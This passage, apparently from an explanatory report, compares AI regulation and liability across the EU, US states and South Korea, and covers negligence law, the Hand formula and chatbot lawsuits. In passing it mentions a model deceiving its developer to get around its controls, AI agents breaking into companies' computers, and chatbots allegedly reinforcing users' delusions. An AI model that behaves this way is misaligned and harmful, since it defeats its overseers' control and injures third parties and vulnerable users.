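The delay may last beyond the new dates. The Omnibus exempts systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. It also clarifies that a provider who has lawfully sold even one unit before that date can keep selling others of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. If the software firm launches its tool in November 2027 and doesn't change the design, it could still sell the tool to employers in 2030, and those employers would not have the deployer's duties either. Public authorities are an exception, with a deadline of 2 August 2030.

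It is hard to predict how long such an exemption will last for a tool built on a general-purpose model. Developers often replace hosted models, and the software firm may have to move its tool to a new one. Since the model does the ranking, a regulator could reasonably call that move a significant change of design. The software firm would then lose its exemption because of the developer's decision.

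The Commission, through the AI Office, supervises the developers of general-purpose models, while national authorities will supervise the software firm and the supermarket. The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model. If the developer sold its own recruitment tool, the AI Office would usually supervise both the model and the tool, but the supermarket would still answer to the national authority.

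Developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the same maximum applies to breaches of the main high-risk duties. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. For small firms with high-risk duties, the limit is whichever figure is *lower*, and the Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger companies known as small mid-caps. A software firm with a turnover of €8 million would risk at most €240,000. The Act has no such rule for model developers, so one of the same size could in theory be fined €15 million, although the Commission must keep penalties proportionate.

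### California, New York and Illinois

The three American state laws on frontier models resemble the European rules on models but rely much more on public disclosure. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how New York brought its law closer to California's when it adopted the same revenue test for large developers and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, copies many of California's definitions word for word.

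| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers, from January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
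| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California and Illinois also require a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* reports that the 72-hour limit was among the most contentious points in New York's negotiations. New York is also creating an office that will register developers, charge them fees and issue regulations. In New York and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for penalties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that victims cannot sue under the Illinois law.

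In California, a large developer's framework must also explain how the developer secures its unreleased models and responds to incidents, and the developer must follow the framework. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part in them. It may not make materially false statements about any of this, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Unlike the EU's Code, California's statute does not forbid a developer to release a model whose risks the developer considers unacceptable, and a developer with a weak framework can comply by following it.

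The definition of an incident probably matters more than whether the deadline for reporting it is 72 hours or 15 days. Suppose someone uses a chatbot to break into a hospital's network, and a patient dies while the records are unavailable. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer would have to report the death within ten days of learning that its model was involved, and perhaps the disruption within two.

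In California and Illinois, the developer would probably not have to report the attack. Both laws require developers to report harm from a catastrophic risk, but one death and a locked network are far below that threshold. A single death must be reported if it follows the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model, but the stranger controlled the model throughout. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around its controls, which did not happen here.

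The two laws also exclude risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, so they incorporate the concept of marginal risk. This exclusion covers only the model's answers, not an agent's actions.

Illinois has the most demanding rule. Once a year, a large developer must hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit requirement a significant obligation with no equivalent in the other two states. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, but doesn't have to test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to hack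 into a hospital's systems.

The penalties are small by European standards. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would risk $3 million for a repeated violation in New York or Illinois, less than two hours' revenue. Bad publicity may deter it more, which fits the laws' main approach of requiring companies to publish information.

None of the three laws gives the supermarket any duties, because American states and cities regulate hiring tools separately. New York City, for example, has since July 2023 enforced a law that bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The United States therefore also separates risky models from risky uses, but through unrelated laws.

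### Whether federal law will override the states

Days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation, the National Law Review reported. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But only an act of Congress or a court ruling can override a state law; an executive order can't. By early December 2026, no federal statute had displaced the three laws.

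Proposals before Congress include the "Great American AI Act", a bipartisan discussion draft under which the federal government would license independent organisations to audit large frontier developers (DLA Piper, 2026). This would apply Illinois's idea nationally. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system.

California and Illinois can each let a developer comply with a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's own, if the federal standard is at least as strict. According to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*, New York's new office can also approve federal alternatives. A modest federal law on reporting could therefore replace part of the state laws with the states' consent. A federal law that blocked state rules without replacing them with equivalent ones would be far more controversial.

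### South Korea's two categories

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines both kinds of rule in one statute, as the EU does. It defines "high-impact" AI by field of use, including energy, health care, lending and hiring. Companies that supply such AI must manage its risks, be able to explain its results as far as technically possible, protect users, and arrange for human supervision. A separate article covers AI systems trained with very large amounts of computing power, whatever their purpose. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry.

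The Korean Act's separate article on powerful AI is much shorter than Article 55 and the Code, and it covers systems, whereas the EU rules cover models. The Korean duties fall on companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. A supermarket that only uses someone else's tool to choose its staff would probably count as a user and have no duties under the Act, but in the EU it would be a deployer with all the duties in Article 26.

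A company faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, if it fails to tell users about its AI, does not appoint a local representative when it needs one, or disobeys an order to correct a violation. A developer that neglects its safety duties therefore risks a fine only if it disobeys a ministry order to correct the problem. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

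### Which measures experts expect to work

Legislators chose most of these duties without much evidence that they reduce harm. The closest thing to a test is a survey of 76 experts by Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. It asked whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful bias. Each range below gives the lowest and highest agreement across the four risks.

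| Measure | Experts who agreed | EU Code | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | Yes | Yes, though California and Illinois define incidents narrowly |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | Yes | Large developers describe their method and publish summaries |
| Independent audit of the model before release | 62–87% | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | No, although Illinois requires audits of compliance |
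| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% | Encouraged as part of a healthy risk culture | Yes, in California and Illinois |
| Limits set by a third party that halt development or release | 51–78% | No, developers set their own | No |

Experts also included the first three measures most often in their preferred combinations, with more than 40% choosing each. At least 91% of the experts considered any given measure technically feasible.

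These opinions are fairly optimistic, because Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that competent regulators supervised them. Only six of the experts (7.9%) worked in industry, compared with about 40% each in academia and the non-profit sector, so the survey included few people who might have pointed out practical difficulties. It is better evidence about which measures deserve a trial than about how much harm they would prevent.

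More than half of the experts supported limits set by a third party for every risk, but neither the Code nor the state laws include them. Such limits would address the Code's weak fourth step, because a developer could no longer decide alone how much risk is acceptable. However, somebody would have to choose the limits, and regulators may not trust the available tests enough to halt a release based on their results.

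There is little evidence yet on whether companies comply. After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents that the AI Office judged insufficient. This suggests that the Office did not get everything it wanted in the first year of the European duties. Outsiders can see less, since signatories of the Code have to publish summaries of their reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

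California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly figures on critical safety incidents, without naming the companies, starting in January 2027. Its Illinois counterpart follows in 2029. Critical safety incidents are defined so narrowly that California's first report could include almost none, even after a year in which AI agents broke into several companies' computers.

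## Negligence and product liability for model developers

Fines under the new statutes go to the government, not to victims. If the stranger's attack locks a hospital's records and a patient dies, her family must rely on older law to get compensation from the model's developer. They would have to show that the developer was careless, in a negligence claim, or that it supplied something defective, in a product liability claim.

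Negligence law is based on the duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to others. A regulator can fine a developer for a missing report even if no harm followed, but only someone who has suffered an injury can sue for negligence. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) gives the example of a driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone. The police can issue a ticket, but nobody has a negligence claim.

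### What the patient's family would have to prove

The family must show duty, breach, causation and damage, each as more likely than not.

Courts now define the duty of care broadly, as a duty not to create unreasonable risks to others, and defendants seldom contest it. But people usually have no duty to stop someone else from doing harm, unless they have custody of that person or have made the danger worse. The family would argue that the developer made it worse, because its model found the flaw and wrote the attack code. The developer has a good reply if the stranger could have got the same help from a free model, so marginal risk may matter even when a court is deciding whether the developer had a duty.

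To show breach, the family must identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken, such as checking the identity of customers who ask for attack code. According to Choi, a developer can't plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, but it doesn't have to adopt cutting-edge research. Following common practice is not a complete defence. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

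Breach is hard to prove without settled standards. For example, there is no agreement on how long a developer should test a model for hacking skills, or how much help with hacking is too much. The main US government framework for managing AI risk cites a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". Medicine also has rival schools of thought, and courts judge doctors by the established customs of their profession. Choi thinks this approach may suit AI better than a single standard of reasonableness. It would spare judges from choosing between technical methods, but it could also let the few companies at the frontier set their own standard.

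Causation has two parts, and the first is whether the harm would have happened anyway. In the earlier example, a model raised each attacker's chance of breaking into a hospital from 0.1% to 0.3%. The model then causes two out of three successful break-ins, so it more likely than not caused any particular one. If the model raises the chance only to 0.15%, it causes one in three. Every victim who relies on these averages then loses, even though the model still causes extra break-ins. Chat logs may provide better evidence, for example by showing that the attacker had failed for weeks until the model found the flaw.

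The second part requires a close enough connection between the carelessness and the harm, and it is probably the weakest point in the family's claim. Courts can refuse liability if the harm was unforeseeable or if somebody else's act intervened, and the stranger's crime is an obvious candidate for such an act. But an intervening crime doesn't always excuse the first party, especially if the risk of that crime is what made the party's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who leaves the lock on a shared front door broken would struggle to argue that a burglary was unforeseeable.

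Choi notes that courts have sometimes treated the hijacking of a system as foreseeable. He thinks developers have a stronger defence when someone else has retrained the model and substantially changed its behaviour. He finds the argument that the model itself was unpredictable much weaker, since the developer chose to release it without proper controls. A developer that has tested its model for hacking skills will also struggle to argue that it never foresaw hacking. Tests required by statute can therefore help victims, but a developer with no duty to test has a reason not to, because the results could be used against it.

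The family can easily show damage. The hospital will find it harder to recover its lost income, because courts often dismiss claims for purely economic loss. A job applicant whom the recruitment tool unfairly rejects has the same problem, so she would normally rely on discrimination law.

### The Hand formula

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge that broke loose should have kept someone on board. He compared the burden of the precaution (*B*) with the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss (*L*). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if:

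*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a developer could spend $3 million a year on a precaution that removes a yearly risk of a $50 billion loss. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $5 million a year, so the developer is obliged to take the precaution. If the risk is 1 in a million, the expected loss is $50,000 a year, and the developer is not obliged to take it.

| Yearly risk of a $50 billion loss | Expected loss | Is the $3 million precaution owed? | Expected payment if the developer has only $10 billion |
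|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $50 million | Yes | $10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $5 million | Yes | $1 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $50,000 | No | $10,000 |

If negligence is judged by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent, a $3 million precaution against a $50 billion disaster is required only when the risk exceeds about 1 in 17,000. Nobody can estimate a model's chance of causing a disaster that precisely. If a court considers risks of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million equally likely, the expected loss is about $2.5 million and the precaution is not required. If it gives the higher figure a 60% chance, the expected loss is just over $3 million and the precaution is required, so a modest disagreement between two expert witnesses could decide the case.

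Courts hear many similar claims about common accidents, and companies gradually learn from them what the law expects. Rare catastrophes produce no such series of cases, so a developer has to act on its own estimate of the probability, which a court can reject only after the loss. A regulator may be just as unsure of the probability, but it can order precautions in advance and require research to improve the estimate.

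The last column of the table shows a different problem. A developer with $10 billion can't pay more than that, however large the loss. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, its expected payment is $1 million a year, so it would save $2 million a year by leaving out a precaution that the law requires. It would need at least $30 billion in assets for the precaution to pay for itself. Google could pay that much, but a startup with an equally dangerous model could not. Compulsory insurance would help, though only up to the amount insurers are willing to cover. If victims could prove their case only half the time, even a company able to pay the full $50 billion would have an expected payment of $2.5 million a year, so it would still save money by leaving the precaution out.

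### SB 1047 and the veto

In 2024 California's legislature tried to make reasonable care a statutory duty for AI developers. SB 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed "an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm" (quoted in Choi). Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or something comparable.

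The state attorney general would have enforced the duty. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered how good its safety protocol was, whether the developer followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. These factors would have given judges more guidance than general negligence law does.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that its requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

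This is essentially the case for regulating uses, but it doesn't cover the stranger, because a bedroom is not a high-risk environment. Newsom also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. That is a fair criticism of the bill's threshold, but it assumes that some models are dangerous in themselves. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies regardless of where a model is used but requires much less of developers. This suggests that the strength of SB 1047's duties may have mattered as much as their target.

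### Google's part in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known American ruling on a model supplier concerns the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, who had formed an attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which ran the service, and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish any of them.

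Goldman (2025) explains in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the judge accepted that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk and could control it. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Goldman, a critic of the ruling, thinks the line between design and content is illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does.

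The judge also let Garcia argue that Google had made a component of the product. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was invented and first built at Google, and that Google helped integrate its models into Character.AI and supplied cloud services. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, Google objected that she had not identified any of its proprietary parts in the app. After the ruling, Google denied having designed or managed the app "or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

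Goldman fears that this reasoning could make any company that supplies a model strictly liable for harm done by products other firms build on it. Developers might then stop letting other firms build on their models. The ruling is probably narrower, because it relied on allegations that Google took a substantial part in building the model into the app. A developer that only sells model access to the firm behind the recruitment tool has done much less. No higher court will rule on the point in this case, because the companies settled it and four related suits in January 2026, according to AWKO Law's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Defendant*.

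### *Raine* and the cases after it

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims of strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, as well as negligence. OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued in a filing that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk for years before using it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer replied, in a statement quoted by ThePrint, that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

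In February 2026 a judge ordered *Raine* coordinated with other claims against OpenAI. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve in all. The order paused challenges to the complaints and did not decide whether OpenAI owed a duty or whether ChatGPT was defective.

One of the twelve is closer to the hospital example because the victim was a bystander. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after months of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. Adams "never used ChatGPT", according to the claim for her death quoted by Fortune (2025). Soelberg's own estate brought a separate federal case. In a procedural ruling in April 2026, a judge refused to pause the federal case while the state case continued (Daily Journal, 2026).

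The lawsuits over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, test the developer's duty to outsiders more directly. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people there and then herself. OpenAI had closed her account in June 2025 after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but she opened another. The claimants allege that two employees who reviewed the first account thought she was a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for telling the police.

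In November OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 suits. One claimant had argued that California's rule requiring psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten should apply, because ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, as it protects books and video games.

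The psychotherapist comparison is weak, since a therapist knows a few patients well and ChatGPT has a vast number of users. But the claimants have a better case on foreseeability than most victims of misuse, because OpenAI's staff had examined this user's conversations. In a Florida case about a shooting at a university, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarises its motion). If a duty arises only once staff notice a threat, companies may prefer not to monitor. A duty to take reasonable care in looking for threats would avoid this incentive but somewhat reduce users' privacy.

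On 3 December the judge in the Tumbler Ridge case ordered the release of most of the shooter's chat logs. She found that OpenAI had not shown that a federal law protecting electronic communications applied to ChatGPT, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Such logs could be crucial in proving causation, though the order does not decide whether OpenAI owed a duty.

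Courts have not settled whether product liability covers a chatbot's answers. In a suit over a man's suicide, Google argues that product liability claims don't suit outputs that change with each conversation (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)). A commentary from AEI suggests that First Amendment protection, if it applies, would defeat most negligence claims too. Developers can't rely on Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, because the model produces the output itself. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue a defamation claim over false statements by Google's chatbot Bard (Claims Journal, 2026).

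### Acting before there is a victim

Some claimants and public authorities use consumer protection law instead, partly because it can apply without proof that a company's conduct injured a particular person. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe without warning of its dangers, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). A federal judge has since returned the case to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

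In a suit filed in San Francisco on 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits ask a court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026), in the trade publication Claims Journal, reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

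The suit avoids the main weakness of negligence law, which is that victims can sue only after they have been harmed. But private claimants under California's unfair competition law must have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, and a risk of future catastrophe doesn't obviously meet that test. A judge may also be reluctant to halt an industry under such a general law when the legislature has recently chosen much milder rules for the same companies.

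The Federal Trade Commission doesn't have to show that it suffered a loss to enforce consumer protection law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

The commission can act against a practice that is likely to cause consumers substantial injury if they can't reasonably avoid the injury and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. This test resembles the Hand formula, but the commission can apply it before an accident. The commission can also act against deception, such as a company misrepresenting its safeguards. It is less clear whether careless testing that harms another business, as at Hugging Face, counts as injuring consumers.

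### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must update their national laws to comply by that date. It replaces a 1985 directive and treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers download it or use it online. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

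Suppose a software firm sells clinics a tool that summarises patients' letters. The model omits a patient's kidney disease, and an ordinary dose of a drug injures her. The firm is the tool's manufacturer. The model is probably a component, although the directive does not mention general-purpose models by name. If a defect in the model made the tool defective, the patient could sue the model's developer, the firm or both. The developer would have a defence if the defect came from the firm's design or instructions.

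A court can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence once a claim is plausible, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. A developer would therefore find it much harder to keep its test results out of court than under ordinary negligence rules in many countries. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely.

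The directive would do little for the hospital that the stranger attacks, because only natural persons can claim under it. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It excludes discrimination and purely economic loss, so the job applicant would gain nothing. The dead patient's family could claim, and somebody else's contribution to the harm would not reduce the developer's liability to them. But they would first have to convince a court that a chatbot is defective if it helps a determined criminal. The developer could also argue that its model supplied only information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product.

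Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds an exempt model into its product is still liable for the product. Publishing a model's weights doesn't automatically exempt it, since a developer may publish them as part of its business.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue for negligence. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care, courts could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. The proposal defined this duty as "a required standard of conduct, set by national or Union law" (quoted by Kierans and colleagues), so a breach of the AI Act might have counted. The Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The hospital's own claim against the developer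 therefore depends on national law.

### Strict liability and its critics

A stricter rule would make developers pay for harm their models cause, however careful they were. The main argument for it, which Choi describes, is that if a developer knows more than anyone else about how to reduce the risk, having to pay for every loss gives it a reason to use that knowledge. The argument is strongest where the developer is also the cheapest cost avoider, meaning the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Courts would not have to estimate whether a precaution was worth $3 million, because the developer would make that calculation itself.

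Choi prefers negligence to strict liability, which he argues is only a penalty if developers don't know how to prevent harm at a reasonable cost. This understates the effect of strict liability, since a developer that can't make a model safer can still delay it or offer it to fewer people. But he is right that courts have moved away from strict liability. Even American product liability law now depends largely on whether a design was reasonable.

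In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht objects more generally to applying product law to AI. A model that tutors millions of children may use the same abilities to help criminals, and a company can't defend itself against one claim by pointing to everyone else it has helped. Leicht also doubts that the categories of user and developer will still apply to more autonomous agents, which may serve many people at once or follow very vague instructions. He cites Dean Ball's argument that strict liability could paralyse deployment, because nobody can predict in detail what such an agent will do.

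The point about benefits applies more to strict liability than to negligence. Under the Hand formula, the burden of a precaution includes the benefits it would destroy, so a filter that blocked every request for security advice could be too burdensome to require. Strict liability doesn't weigh those benefits. Even so, companies that sell useful products can usually cover the cost of accidents through their prices, but developers that publish models for free can't.

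Autonomy is a harder problem for product liability than for negligence. Hugging Face bought nothing from OpenAI, and OpenAI had not released the research model that was mainly responsible, so it would be odd to call that model a defective product. A court could still decide whether OpenAI secured its test environment with reasonable care, and no third party's crime broke the chain of causation. Strict liability could also cover the case if courts applied it to testing dangerous models as an activity, as American courts already do with blasting.

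Strict liability would not solve the problem of losses larger than a company's assets. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, suggests adding punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes. In the earlier example, a developer with $10 billion could not pay $40 billion of a $50 billion loss. If the annual risk of that loss is 1 in 10,000, the expected unpaid amount is $4 million a year. If a related near miss happens once every 100 years on average, damages of $400 million for each one would restore the developer's incentive to prevent the loss. To set the right amount, however, a court would need to know how often near misses turn into catastrophes, and nobody can estimate that kind of probability well.

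Under strict liability, the patient's family would not have to prove breach, but they would still have to prove causation. They would need to show that the harm would not have happened without the model and that the stranger's crime did not break the chain of causation.

### How safety statutes could inform reasonable care

Detailed safety statutes could help courts decide whether a developer breached its duty of care. In many American states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence, or at least as evidence of it, if lawmakers meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. A developer that skipped a required test could not then argue that reasonable companies disagree about testing.

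California's SB 53 would give plaintiffs only limited help. It is aimed at catastrophes, so a developer could argue that the legislature did not write it to prevent an individual death in a hospital. It also lets each company write its own safety framework. A company that broke its published promises would look bad in front of a jury, but a plaintiff would have less of this evidence to use against a company that had promised little.

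Under the new Product Liability Directive, European courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage in question. It is still unclear whether a developer's duties under Article 55 of the AI Act count as such requirements.

A jury in the United States may also treat a voluntary standard as evidence of what is reasonable, though it can still disagree with the standard. Kierans and colleagues make the stronger claim that such standards already carry legal force there, because courts look at what is reasonable as well as what is common. The EU's Code of Practice could be used as evidence even in an American court, because its steps are fairly specific. A lawyer for the patient's family could ask why a developer that had promised to follow the Code left out one of its steps.

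In return, companies will most likely want a rule that anyone who meets the standard can't be sued. Choi would treat compliance as persuasive evidence of reasonable care but not automatic proof, which seems right for models that change every few months. With complete immunity, a developer that discovered a new danger the week after passing its tests would have no legal reason to address it until somebody updated the standard.
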